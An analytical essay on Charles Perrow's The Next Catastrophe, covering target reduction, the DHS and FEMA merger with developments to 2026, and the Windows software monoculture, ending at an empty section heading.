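# Charles Perrow's The Next Catastrophe (2007): concentration, vulnerability and software monocultures

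## From Normal Accidents to smaller targets: the book's argument, 1984–2007

*The Next Catastrophe* (2007) is about why disasters do so much damage in the United States and how the country could limit that damage. Its author, Charles Perrow (1925–2019), was an American sociologist who studied how organisations work and fail, and taught at Yale from 1981. He made his name with *Normal Accidents* (1984), which explained why some technologies break down however carefully people run them.

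In the later book, Perrow argues that organisations will always fail to prevent some disasters, so the country should also reduce what a disaster can hit. That would mean keeping smaller amounts of hazardous material in one place, settling fewer people on floodplains and exposed coasts, and breaking up firms that control vital services. He calls this target reduction, or shrinking the targets, and recommends it whatever the cause of the disaster.

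### Normal accidents

The earlier theory began with the partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A US government commission asked Perrow to help investigate, although, as IEEE Spectrum reported, industrial accidents were new to him. Investigators at the time usually blamed a faulty machine or a careless operator. Perrow read the reports and saw several small faults, each of which the plant could have withstood alone.

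The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves in their pipes shut, so no water got through. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light showed only that the valve had been sent an electrical command to close. Cooling water drained away for more than two hours. Meanwhile, another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling and the core overheated.

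Two properties of the plant made this possible. One is interactive complexity, meaning that the parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not expect. The other is tight coupling, meaning that the process leaves no slack to stop, reverse or make substitutions, so a failure spreads before anyone understands it. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow treated these as separate dimensions of risk. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but has plenty of slack. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because an occasional runaway failure is inherent in the design, even though such accidents are rare. Extra safety devices offer limited help because they also add complexity. Perrow proposed rebuilding such systems from separable modules, so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the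 others, or abandoning the technology if a failure could be catastrophic.

Few famous disasters meet Perrow's strict definition of a normal accident, in which everyone tries hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) excluded the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 and the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011. Fukushima's operator eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Perrow argued that bad management caused these disasters and that complexity and coupling made them worse.

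Normal accidents are hard to distinguish from preventable ones. Even Three Mile Island had a precursor in 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at an Ohio plant, but the lesson never reached the Pennsylvania operators. This difficulty counts in favour of the 2007 book. A theory of complex, tightly coupled systems offers no remedy for managers who ignore warnings, or for a hurricane or a bomb. Perrow needed a remedy that would work even if nobody had correctly identified the cause.

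### Why the usual defences fall short

Perrow sorts failures into three kinds, which the sociologist Kathleen Tierney sets out in a review for The American Prospect. In the ordinary kind, organisational failure, workers and managers do their jobs badly because of inertia, complacency, lost expertise or lack of money, or they follow everyday rules in an emergency. Tierney's example is the response of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005.

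Executives also cause failures. Tierney cites the Bush administration's failure to anticipate the attacks of 11 September 2001, which sounds like a blunder. The reviewer in American Scientist (2008) describes a narrower kind of failure, in which top executives knowingly make choices that harm their organisations, their customers and the environment. This narrower kind supports Perrow's argument better, because training and better information can correct a blunder but have little effect on risks that people take deliberately for gain.

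The remaining kind of failure is weak regulation, which ought to catch the other two. Agencies fail to enforce standards, sometimes because the industries they oversee have captured them, and legislators do not pass the rules that new hazards require. Perrow's account of all three rests on his general view of organisations as tools that people inside and outside them can use for ends other than the official ones.

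Perrow, in *The Next Catastrophe*, then goes through what governments already do.

- **Response.** Emergency services lack money and training, and officials expect the public to panic. Research on disasters finds that panic is rare and that neighbours and passers-by are usually the first effective rescuers. Officials who believe otherwise withhold information and centralise command, which hampers the local units that know the ground.
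- **Damage limitation.** This means building codes and evacuation plans. Governments often leave the codes unenforced, and Katrina exposed how unrealistic the plans could be.
- **Prevention.** Perrow considers this the most developed of the three, perhaps because companies earn more from sensors and alarms than from training firefighters. The new Department of Homeland Security is his textbook case of organisational failure.

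He wants all of this work to continue. "Instead of focusing only on preventing disasters and coping with their aftermath", he writes on the first page, Americans "should reduce the size of vulnerable targets". Paul Stockton (2007), reviewing *The Next Catastrophe* for the journal *Homeland Security Affairs*, quotes the sentence without the word "only", which makes Perrow seem to reject prevention. In chapter 9, Perrow separates an "inevitable inadequacy", which comes from the limits of organisations, from an "avoidable inadequacy", the failure to shrink the targets (passage reproduced in Understanding Society's *Thinking about disaster*).

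The word "inevitable" needs qualifying. Perrow calls FEMA a model agency in the mid-1990s, so organisations can evidently do this work well for years at a time. He can defend a weaker claim, that no country can count on its good agencies staying good. That is enough for his purpose, since a chlorine tank or a floodplain suburb will outlast several administrations.

### Three concentrations

How much harm a failure does depends on what it can reach. Perrow traces vulnerability to three kinds of concentration. The first is of energy, by which he means explosive, toxic and flammable substances, and dams, though he thinks the country can do little about dams. The second is of people in risky places, especially near such substances. The third is of economic and political power, as in electricity, food production and software, where his example is Microsoft's Windows.

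Perrow argues that powerful firms obtain deregulation, which leads them to gather hazards into larger stores, and that these stores tend to be where many people live. A milder version of this happened in the airline industry. Deregulation under President Carter at first brought more carriers and lower fares. From the 1990s, with weaker antitrust enforcement, the industry became concentrated again and routed its passengers through a few hub airports. A computer breakdown at one hub can now paralyse air travel across a region.

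Chlorine is the clearest case of concentrated energy. Railways carry it through American cities in ninety-ton tank cars, which Perrow calls weapons of mass destruction that terrorists need not smuggle in. He estimates that a release could endanger up to seven million people (p. 2), though this is the number at risk, not the likely death toll. A tornado, a derailment or a small bomb could open a tank. Perrow would send the trains around large cities and put less chlorine in each shipment. Stockton found neither measure in the freight rail plan that the Department of Homeland Security issued in 2007. The plan recommended secure storage yards, faster movement and fewer unattended cars, which make a release less likely but do not reduce the amount of chlorine in each tank.

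Perrow uses the Mississippi as his example of concentrated population. The flood of 1993 destroyed at least 10,000 homes and damaged another 40,000 across nine states, according to St. Louis Public Radio. Dudley (2008) reports in *We'll Go Down To The River* that builders have since put 28,000 new homes on the floodplain in the St. Louis area alone, along with offices, industrial parks and a giant strip mall on land that had been under ten feet of water. Perrow blames subsidised insurance, federal money for rebuilding and local governments that want growth. The new buildings depend on levees, which keep out ordinary floods and so encourage people to build more behind them. In *Flood Trends and Global Change*, Thomas Loster, an analyst at the reinsurer Munich Re, lists "often immoderate trust in flood protection systems" among the reasons why flood losses have grown.

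The electricity grid, Perrow's case of concentrated power, fits his argument less well. In August 2003 sagging lines touched tree branches in Ohio, and the failure spread until some 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Perrow blames poor management in an increasingly concentrated industry, and argues that breaking the industry up would "uncouple the vulnerabilities". But the blackout spread because many companies' lines formed one connected system. A small utility that neglected its trees could have started the same cascade. The case is good evidence of tight coupling, but to use it against large firms Perrow also has to show that size or deregulation caused the neglect.

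Perrow concedes at the outset that target reduction has limits. People will go on living in earthquake zones. Epidemics reach small towns as well as cities, and a biological or radiological attack could spread so widely that the size of the target would not matter. He expects target reduction to help much more with storms, floods, fires, industrial accidents and attacks on large sites. He suggests that New Orleans could have served as a port with a third of its 450,000 people, which would have made it far easier to defend and evacuate.

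He also ranks natural disasters as the greatest threat, followed by industrial disasters and then terrorism. This order was unusual in the years after 2001, but little in the argument depends on it. Perrow writes that he would recommend every deconcentration he proposes even if terrorism disappeared.

### What the loss figures show

Perrow's figures for major natural disasters (p. 14) rise from 20 events costing $38 billion in 1950–59 to 82 costing $535 billion in 1990–99, in 1998 dollars. These are almost certainly worldwide totals, though in a book about the United States they read as American ones. Cutter (2001), in *Trends in Disaster Losses*, put all US hurricane damage from 1975 to 1998 at just over $75 billion, and hurricanes were the country's second most costly hazard. Munich Re's *Annual Review* (2003) lists 20 great natural catastrophes worldwide in the 1950s, with losses of $42.1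 billion in 2002 dollars, or $38 billion in 1998 dollars when adjusted using US consumer prices. For the 1990s it lists 91 events and $659.9 billion in losses. Perrow's lower numbers for that decade probably come from an earlier edition of the same series.

So the figures are not direct evidence about American deregulation or American suburbs. Whether they show concentration at all depends on how much of the rise comes simply from more people having more to lose. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, compared losses with population growth in 2001. Its *Attribution Analyses of Loss Trends* reports that losses from large catastrophes grew by a factor of 10.3 over fifty years, after inflation, while population grew by a factor of 2.4. World output per person nearly tripled in the same period. Together, growth in population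 and income accounts for roughly a sevenfold rise in losses, which is most of the increase. Single events also affect the totals. About a quarter of Munich Re's figure for the 1990s falls in 1995, the year of the Kobe earthquake in Japan.

Researchers separate these causes more carefully by normalising losses. They estimate what each past disaster would cost today by multiplying the recorded loss by the growth since then in prices, population and wealth per head. If the adjusted losses show no trend, growth in exposure is enough to explain the rise in recorded losses. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) found that this increase in exposed value was the dominant signal in the record. This fits Perrow's view that natural forces have changed little while the targets have grown.

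However, exposed value can grow because a country becomes richer and more populous everywhere, floodplains included, or because people and property shift towards the floodplains. Perrow's complaint about perverse incentives is about the second. Normalising by the growth of the affected county removes both effects. Separating them would require comparing growth in risky places with growth elsewhere, which totals by decade do not allow. The count of events also depends on exposure. Munich Re calls a catastrophe "great" when it overwhelms a region's ability to help itself, for instance by killing thousands or leaving hundreds of thousands homeless, so the same storm is more likely to qualify as more people move into its path.

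### When does splitting a target help?

Suppose a company can keep ninety tons of a toxic chemical in one store or in nine stores of ten tons each. Each store has a 1% chance per year of releasing everything in it, and the stores fail independently.

| | One 90-ton store | Nine 10-ton stores |
|---|---|---|
| Average release per year | 0.9 tons | 0.9 tons |
| Chance of at least one release in a year | 1% | about 8.6% |
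| Release from a single failure | 90 tons | 10 tons |

The average release is 0.9 tons a year either way, since 1% of ninety tons equals nine times 1% of ten tons. The chance that all nine stores get through a year safely is 0.99 to the ninth power, or about 91.4%, which leaves an 8.6% chance of at least one release. Splitting therefore replaces a rare large accident with more frequent small ones. Two or more stores would fail in the same year only about once in 290 years.

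That exchange is worth making if harm rises faster than the amount released. A large cloud may reach a town that a small one would miss, or injure more people than the hospitals can treat. If harm were proportional to the amount released raised to the power 1.5, for example, the expected damage from the nine stores would be a third of that from the single one. But if ten tons would force the same evacuation as ninety, nine sites would mean about nine times as many evacuations.

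Splitting also helps if small stores are safer or less tempting to attackers, because the 1% chance of a release at each site then falls. That chance could just as well rise, since nine small sites may have less expert staff than one large one, and at 2% each the average release doubles. The surest gain comes from also shrinking the total stock. Perrow asks for this in the chemical industry, where he wants both less toxic materials and smaller stores (pp. 176–77).

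This argument holds only if the stores fail independently. Nine tanks on one floodplain, or under one negligent owner, can fail together, so the worst case is again ninety tons. Dispersal therefore has to separate the causes of failure as well as the tanks. Even then, nine neighbourhoods instead of one live beside a hazard, and the reviewer in American Scientist objects that lower density only moves risk around.

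### Small firms and campaign money

Companies build large plants and stores because they are usually cheaper per unit, and The American Prospect review names economies of scale as a cause of concentration. Perrow argues that for electricity, deconcentration would "barely decrease efficiency". His more general answer is the network of small firms, which he discusses in part of the final chapter and an appendix. In these networks, many independent producers share workers, customers and new techniques. This gives them some of the advantages of a large company, and the failure of one does not stop the rest.

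Perrow found a historical model in American textiles. In the nineteenth century, New England's huge mills made cheap cloth in bulk with technology that hardly changed. They owned their towns and were vulnerable to fires, floods and slumps. An industry of the same size around Philadelphia consisted of small family firms. When one ran out of orders, its workers moved to another nearby and took innovations with them. Perrow attributes the difference largely to law, which favoured the accumulation of capital in Massachusetts and spending on public services such as transport in Pennsylvania. Both industries declined from the end of the century, under competition from abroad and from cheaper labour in the South.

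The example supports his claim that law helps determine how large firms become, but it is weaker evidence that small firms can compete on cost. The Philadelphia firms prospered alongside mass producers without matching their prices because they made better, more expensive fabrics. Buyers of chlorine or electricity mostly want a standard product as cheaply as possible, so a network of small producers would have a harder time in those markets.

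Deconcentration on this scale would need a strong regulator. The review *Risky business*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that Perrow wants a more centralised regulatory system and more dispersed firms. He doubts that Congress would create such a system while its members depend on industry for campaign money, and he singles out the chemical industry's contributions (p. 200). He therefore calls full public financing of election campaigns, or at least serious limits on spending, "probably the most important reform" for reducing vulnerability (p. 316).

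A partial counterexample soon followed. In 2007, both houses of Congress voted to let states regulate chemical plants more strictly than the federal government did, even though no such reform was in place and the industry and the Bush administration opposed the measure. Stockton hypothesizes that the sponsors won by presenting it as a matter of national security. When he wrote, the two houses had not yet agreed on a common text, and the president could still veto it.

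## The critique of the Department of Homeland Security, from 2001 to the present

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in November 2002 in response to the September 11 attacks. *The Disaster after 9/11* (Perrow, 2006), an earlier version of the book's fourth chapter, argues that the government should have coordinated its existing agencies from the White House instead of merging twenty-two of them. Perrow gives good evidence that the merger did harm, but much less that coordination would have worked better.

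### Three designs

Perrow takes the options for organizing homeland security from the political scientist Charles Wise. The simplest was for the president to appoint a coordinator by executive order. President Bush tried this in October 2001, when he made Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania, head of a White House office of about fifty people. Ridge commanded none of the agencies, and to make them cooperate he needed the president's support against the budget office, the FBI and the CIA.

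Congress could instead have given the coordinator a legal mandate. The Gilmore Commission, a federal panel on terrorism formed in 1999, recommended this in December 2000. The coordinator would still have worked in the president's office, but under laws written by Congress, so the president and Congress would have shared control. Eighty-eight congressional committees and subcommittees had some claim to oversee counterterrorism, and the commission wanted one powerful committee in each chamber to override them.

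The remaining option was a new department, and Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to create one, based on the findings of the Hart-Rudman commission. The president would nominate its secretary, while Congress would control its budget, staffing and mission, and the existing committees would keep most of their power.

Perrow thinks a department was chosen over a White House office mainly because Bush took little interest in the office. Ridge soon complained that he had to clear everything with the president's chief of staff. Members of Congress wanted control of a large new programme, and they had little control over a presidential assistant whom they did not confirm. Committee chairs would not give way to the overriding committees that the Gilmore Commission proposed. Bush resisted Lieberman's bill for months and then, in June 2002, proposed an even larger department. Richard Clarke,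 a White House counterterrorism adviser, thought Bush expected to get a department anyway and did not want the law named after Lieberman, the Democrats' vice-presidential candidate in 2000.

Perrow attributes the department's centralised design largely to Congress, but *The Homeland Security Hash*, in the Wilson Quarterly, gives the White House more of the responsibility. Five presidential aides, told to think big, designed the merger in secret within weeks. One of them chose a nuclear laboratory for possible inclusion by telephoning a friend. Their plan had no policy-planning staff or chief intelligence officer, both of which the department acquired only in 2005. The department's extreme size came from the same White House that Perrow would have put in charge of coordination.

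Perrow calls Congress "the clear winner" of the contest, but he reports a related objection from Laura Donohue, a colleague at Stanford. She pointed out that Congress had mostly kept the control it already had, while the executive took the actions that mattered. The Justice Department expanded its powers without effective oversight, and the intelligence agencies stayed outside DHS. When Congress stopped funding a set of Pentagon data-mining projects, the projects moved to the National Security Agency, the CIA and the FBI. Perrow accepts that the result was less clear-cut than he had suggested.

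### Coordination and control

Perrow prefers the White House office because it could coordinate agencies without controlling them. In a decentralised system, agencies keep their own specialists and decide for themselves how to act. The system fragments only if nobody sets a common policy, checks that the agencies follow it and makes them share information. A coordinator does those things without issuing detailed orders. Ridge's office could, for example, have insisted that the FBI and CIA exchange staff. The Clinton administration had ordered such exchanges, but nobody followed up and they never happened. Perrow thinks central orders can work in a small or medium-sized agency whose staff do similar work, but hardly ever in a huge one with many different tasks.

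His best example is the anthrax mailed shortly after the September 11 attacks. The Centers for Disease Control knew anthrax as a disease of animals and farm workers, and had no established contacts at the FBI. One official reached the right office only because she had befriended an FBI agent at an unrelated conference a year earlier. Perrow concludes that agencies need joint exercises and meetings so that their staff know one another before an emergency.

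However, health officials also lacked authority over post offices and other federal buildings, and friendships would not have given them any. The Gilmore Commission worried about this kind of gap. It called the federal programmes "fragmented, uncoordinated, and politically unaccountable", and said there was no national strategy because nobody could direct all the agencies. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission reasoned similarly about intelligence. The fifteen intelligence agencies had failed to share what they knew, so the commission wanted a director with power over their budgets and senior appointments.

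Perrow thinks central authority is easy for commissions to recommend. He counters with the political scientist Thomas Hammond's argument that every way of organising intelligence has serious drawbacks. A structure that is good for collecting information may be poor for distributing it, and acting quickly on a lead may destroy the source. Hammond's argument is a reason to expect little from any reorganisation, but it applies to decentralised structures too.

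Some experts went further than Perrow and argued that a decentralised enemy calls for a decentralised response. They reasoned that loose networks of terrorists act unpredictably, so police, border guards and emergency crews need freedom to improvise. Perrow finds this sensible, but he admits that its advocates "have not offered compelling theoretical arguments". Unlike a small group of attackers, who can act alone, defenders often have to combine clues from several places to see an attack coming. Perrow allows for this by leaving threat assessment and warnings to a central authority.

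### What the merger cost

DHS brought together 180,000 employees and 650 separate computer systems. Officials advertised a budget of $40 billion, but a third of that went to other bodies such as the Pentagon, and five of the agencies brought $19 billion of existing money with them. At most about $8 billion was new money for the department. Ridge said he and his top assistants testified to Congress 160 times in the first year. The eighty-eight congressional committees and subcommittees overseeing the agencies survived the merger, and Moore, in *Creation of DHS, intelligence office a 'cautionary tale'*, gave the same number in 2011. The agencies would have answered to them under a White House coordinator too, though. Perrow also sees some value in the committees, since they can publicise an agency's lack of money when the agency cannot.

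The clearest harm was to FEMA, which President Carter founded in 1979 by combining several disaster agencies. President Reagan's first appointee shifted its focus to nuclear attack and the rounding up of domestic radicals, and it handled Hurricane Andrew badly in 1992. It recovered in the Clinton years under James Lee Witt, an experienced emergency manager. In July 2002, researchers at the Brookings Institution warned that FEMA would probably be less effective in natural disasters if it were merged into the department, because its time and attention would go to other tasks. They wanted it to remain independent.

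*The Wilson Quarterly* reports that by the time Hurricane Katrina struck three years later, DHS had cut FEMA's natural-disaster budget to pay for counterterrorism, and dozens of senior executives had left. FEMA's head had lost direct access to the president, and the department had taken responsibility for preparedness away from FEMA only weeks earlier. Kathleen Tierney, in the Social Science Research Council's *The Red Pill*, adds that communities had to plan for fifteen emergencies, thirteen of which involved terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or epidemics.

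These events fit the Brookings warning closely, but the merger was not the only cause. Tierney dates FEMA's decline from 2001, when Bush's campaign manager took over the agency and brought in new political appointees. She calls the Witt years an anomaly. FEMA had also been independent when Reagan's appointee redirected it and when it failed after Andrew. Perrow discussed the limits of blaming the merger in a 2005 article, *Using Organizations: The Case of FEMA*. In 2006 he called it "plausible" that the merger, the emphasis on terrorism and Bush's inattention together explain much of the failure.

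His figures for the Coast Guard are weaker evidence. The Coast Guard's work against drug smuggling fell by 60% and its enforcement of fishing rules by 38%, but both declines date from the September 11 attacks, not from the merger. Perrow wanted a coordinator to move FBI staff from drug cases to terrorism. Any government that gave its agencies new security work without much more money would have displaced some of their old work.

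DHS had money to distribute, which also gave people plenty of opportunity to use the department for their own ends. Federal security grants came to $61 per person in Wyoming, $25 in New York and $14 in California. The Patriot Act of 2001 divided 40% of the money equally among the states, under a formula written by Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont, and the executive distributed the rest by population instead of risk. This reflects worse on the Senate than on the merger that created DHS, because the law came a year before DHS existed and the Senate kept the formula although the House and the White House wanted to change it. In December 2004 DHS found a way around the formula and raised New York City's grant from $47 million to $208 million.

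Perrow also complains that New York City's share of a separate fund for high-threat cities fell from a planned 25% to 7%. But the fund grew from $100 million to $675 million, so the city's money rose from a planned $25 million to about $47 million.

The number of lobbyists whose registrations mentioned "homeland", "security" or "terror" grew from 157 at the start of 2002 to 569 in April 2003. Much of this rise would probably have followed the new spending however the government had organized homeland security. Perrow preferred a White House office, but four of Ridge's senior deputies became homeland security lobbyists after working in one.

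The merger played a more direct part in Bush's attempt to weaken civil-service rules. He demanded that the transferred employees lose their civil-service status. Officials then drafted regulations that linked pay to performance, restricted union bargaining and sped up discipline for 110,000 of them. By October 2005 a federal judge had twice ruled the regulations invalid.

Perrow's last charge is that the department lost expertise. The administration announced that 795 FBI cybersecurity staff would move to DHS, but only 22 did, because the FBI offered higher status and more reliable funding. More than fifteen people declined to apply for the department's top intelligence post. The departures of well-known counterterrorism officials are less relevant. Clarke left the government before DHS opened in March 2003, and Rand Beers, who Perrow says had spent seven months in the department, resigned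 the same month it opened over the focus on Iraq.

### Would a coordinator have done better?

The cybersecurity transfer, the civil-service dispute and the disruption at FEMA all show costs of the merger itself. Perrow infers that the White House could have made the same improvements in border, airline and port security without merging the agencies. That is possible, but the only trial of his preferred design, Ridge's office, achieved little between October 2001 and July 2002. Perrow blames the president for this and adds that Ridge "apparently" opposed a reorganisation, but the Wilson Quarterly reports that Ridge found his office too weak and began pushing to merge the border agencies.

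Perrow's main precedent is the government's response to a feared attack at the end of 1999. President Clinton shared his intelligence briefings with up to twenty-five people, and officials alerted airports and border guards, who caught a terrorist linked to al-Qaeda. Later in the article, Perrow writes that a man with explosives meant for Los Angeles airport was caught "almost accidentally" at the Canadian border. This was the same arrest, so the 1999 case is poor evidence for coordination.

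Perrow concedes that a White House office, unlike a department, needs "exceptional activism" from the president's staff. He concludes that leadership matters more than structure. Yet *The Next Catastrophe* advises the country to plan for organisations that fail, and by that standard an office that works only under an attentive president is a poor choice. The Gilmore Commission's coordinator, whose legal powers would have outlasted a president's interest, fits the book's outlook better. Perrow's doubts about that plan mostly concern the proposed congressional committees, not the coordinator.

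### DHS and FEMA in 2025 and 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, classed DHS as high-risk within a year of its creation. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2025) reports that DHS management is still on the High-Risk List, but only for information technology and finance. The merged agencies brought nineteen financial systems with them, and GAO found that DHS still needed to modernise its components' systems more than two decades later. This supports Perrow's complaint about scale. He cited research that private mergers take five to seven years to work. However, the narrower listing does mean that DHS has fixed some of its early management problems.

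DHS has also lost expertise recently, but not because of the merger. Some of its purchasing programmes have lost as much as a fifth of their staff, and in October 2025 the department dissolved an office that oversaw them, according to a GAO review reported in HSToday's *DHS Acquisition Costs Rise by $11.4B as Programs Adapt to Changing Conditions*.

FEMA has survived an attempt to abolish it. In January 2025 President Trump created a council to review the agency, and its co-chair Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, repeated his calls to eliminate FEMA in its existing form. According to the Congressional Research Service, the final report the council approved on 7 May 2026 instead proposed a smaller FEMA and a larger role for the states. Hersher reports in *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* (2026) that David Richardson, who led FEMA for part of 2025, has since said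 the administration gave up on elimination.

FEMA also remains inside DHS. A House committee passed a bill to take it out in September 2025 (Recamara, 2026, *NAMIC urges Congress to pass FEMA reform bill amid mounting disaster backlog*). The full House had not voted on the bill by mid-July 2026, according to *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill* (Davidson, 2026). FEMA's new head, Cameron Hamilton, told a House panel in November that the agency needed reform but gave no details (News From The States, 2026, *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes*).

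The bill would give FEMA the independence that Brookings recommended in 2002, so it is relevant to Perrow's complaint about displaced missions. It would not prevent another upheaval like that of 2025, which came from a president who wanted a smaller agency. Nor would it end the political use of disaster aid, because the president would still decide which requests to approve. Perrow wrote that presidents favoured politically important areas when they declared disasters. In July 2026 the Associated Press article *Trump is taking longer to approve disaster aid and denying Democratic states* reported that Trump was refusing requests from Democratic states more often.

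One of the council's proposals comes closer to what Perrow wanted from the security grants. FEMA now reimburses states for rebuilding public facilities after assessing the damage site by site. Under the proposal, it would instead pay a lump sum at the start, based on the type of hazard and the number of people affected. The Congressional Research Service expects many of the proposed grant changes to require legislation.

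In October 2026 Hamilton told state officials to build up their reserves and handle most disasters without federal help, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own* (2026). This is a form of decentralisation, but Perrow also wanted common direction and better-funded local services. He cited a 2003 Council on Foreign Relations estimate that federal spending on emergency responders would have to rise from $5.4 billion to $25.1 billion a year if the federal government alone were to close the funding gap. Under Hamilton's plan, the states would have to pay more of the cost themselves.

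## The internet and the Microsoft monoculture, from 2003 to the present

In September 2003, Dan Geer and six other computer-security specialists published *CyberInsecurity*, a report on the danger of running nearly all the world's computers on Microsoft Windows. They called this a monoculture, by analogy with farming. A blight can destroy a farmer's whole harvest if he plants one variety of corn, but only part of it if he plants several. Similarly, anyone who found a flaw in Windows could attack almost every computer. Geer and his co-authors suggested that no operating system should run more than half the computers in government or a critical industry.

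Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @stake after the report appeared, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). The report's publisher was a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors, and Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* suggested this may have undermined the authors' independence. Perrow made their argument central to chapter 8 of *The Next Catastrophe*.

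### The highway and the cars

Perrow compares the internet to a well-designed highway and the devices on it to unsafe cars (p. 249). The internet is reliable because it is decentralised. A computer breaks each message into packets, which can travel by different routes, so traffic can go around a failed connection. No company owns the rules for exchanging data, and largely voluntary bodies maintain them. Perrow thought this design offered lessons for other vital services.

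Perrow also claims that such networks "are not subject to the perils of concentration" (p. 279), which goes too far. The internet is a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have very many links and most points have only a few. The physicists he cites found that these networks survive random failures well but collapse if someone disables the hubs. Perrow reports this finding and notes that the voluntary bodies defended the hubs well.

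Perrow feared that mergers among internet providers would create larger targets. US regulators had freed the owners of cables and telephone lines from the duty to carry everyone's traffic, so those owners could shut out smaller providers. In 2003 the company VeriSign proposed that volunteers no longer run the root servers, which sit at the top of the internet's address system (p. 283). But most of his evidence concerns prices and access to websites, and he describes no merger that caused an outage.

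### Two claims about Windows

Perrow's first claim, which Geer also made, is that computers running the same software have the same flaws. Windows ran on 90 to 95% of the computers on the internet, so one worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) could in theory disable nearly all of them.

Perrow's second claim is that integrated design makes it easier for an attacker who exploits a flaw in one part of a system to reach others. Microsoft built features such as its Internet Explorer browser into Windows instead of offering them as separate modules. This problem is separate from market share, because four competing systems could all be badly integrated. A well-designed modular system could still have the same flaw on every machine if everyone used it.

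Perrow thinks Microsoft chose integration because it was profitable (pp. 262–65). A competitor can sell a better browser if the browser is a separate module, but most customers will use the one that comes with Windows if they can't remove it. Adding a feature to an existing design is also faster than redesigning the system to keep it simple. Users suffered crashes and break-ins, and most could not easily leave. Perrow's 2008 draft article quotes a 1997 memo in which a Microsoft manager wrote that the cost of switching gave customers "the patience to stick with Windows". Even the Department of Homeland Security bought Microsoft software for about 140,000 users, and three weeks later a critical flaw emerged in nearly every version of Windows (p. 267).

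The evidence about Microsoft's motives is fairly good, since a federal court rejected the company's claim that it had integrated the browser for efficiency. The evidence about security is weaker. In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow (2008) relies partly on blog comments and private messages from programmers, and he admits that he cannot say whether attackers gain control of Windows more easily than of other systems.

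### Slammer at Davis-Besse

In January 2003, a worm called Slammer attacked Microsoft's database program, SQL Server. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, it disabled a safety monitoring system for nearly five hours. According to Information Security News, the worm entered through a contractor's network, which had a line into the plant's office network that bypassed the firewall. It then reached the operations network and produced so much traffic that the monitoring system and another computer stopped working.

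Perrow writes that the Slammer worm "disabled a nuclear power plant for hours" (p. 263), but the plant had been shut since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the reactor head. Slammer disabled two computers there. One, a monitor, had an analogue backup that the worm did not affect, according to OODA Loop (2003). In his 2008 draft, Perrow acknowledges that the plant was off-line and says that there could otherwise have been a nuclear disaster. That is doubtful, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues Information Notice on Potential of Nuclear Power Plant Network* (2003) states that losing the computers did not affect safe operation. But operators use both to follow pressure and temperature during accidents, as CBS News' *Nuke Plants Get Internet Warning* explains, so losing them then could have made an accident harder to control.

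Slammer is also an awkward example of a monoculture, because Microsoft had no monopoly in database programs. The damage at Davis-Besse came from congestion, so closing the contractor's line would have helped, but using a different operating system on the monitor probably would not have. The worm fits the claim about integration somewhat better, because Microsoft had packaged a version of SQL Server with other products. That gave Slammer more machines to attack, including some whose owners may not have known they were running a database.

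### Perrow's remedies

Perrow wants the government to use its buying power. It accounted for about 42% of spending on software and computing services, so it could create a market for secure products by insisting on them (p. 270). He also favours making software companies liable for security failures, which would lead them to buy insurance and give insurers a reason to demand better protection. Economists whose work he cites proposed compulsory reporting of break-ins, with the government publishing totals but not victims' names.

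Perrow praises Massachusetts, which in 2005 required state offices to save documents in an open format that Microsoft Office did not support. The state expected to spend about $5 million, compared with $50 million for the next version of Office (p. 268). In his conclusions, he describes the state as "requiring open sourcing of its operating systems and software" (p. 285), but the rule covered only document formats.

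A more drastic remedy was to break up Microsoft. The judge in the government's antitrust case proposed separating Windows from the company's other software, but that would have left one company in charge of Windows. Perrow describes a group of economists' proposal for three competing Windows companies instead (pp. 273–74). The three would have competed on security, but they would have started with the same code and flaws. Their products would have become independent only as the companies rewrote them, while customers would have wanted them to stay compatible.

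Perrow also hoped that people would soon rent software over the internet, as they now do from cloud companies, and so depend less on Windows. He warned that a company such as Google could dominate this new market and then neglect security as Microsoft had (p. 273).

### What would four operating systems change?

Suppose every operating system has a 10% chance each year of a flaw that disables all the computers running it. A country can use one system everywhere, or split its computers equally among four systems that fail independently.

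| Chance in one year | One shared system | Four independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| All computers disabled | 10% | 0.01% |
| At least half disabled | 10% | about 5% |
| At least some disabled | 10% | about 34% |
| Average share disabled | 10% | 10% |

The probability that all four systems fail together is 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand, while the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The trade-off is the same as with the chemical stores.

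Whether diversity helps depends on what the surviving computers can do. If four hospitals each use a different system and can work alone, one failure leaves three hospitals open. But if a payment must pass through all four systems, any failure will stop it, and diversity raises the risk from 10% to 34%. Perrow suggests that a nuclear plant could keep three systems and need only one of them (p. 267). In this example, the chance of all three failing in the same year would be 0.1%.

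Perrow also expected hackers to divide their efforts among the competing systems, which would lower the 10% figure, but a small market share does not guarantee this. In a 2008 contest that Perrow describes, hackers broke into an Apple computer in two minutes. Microsoft's Vista survived for a day, and they never broke into the Linux machine.

### Objections to the monoculture argument

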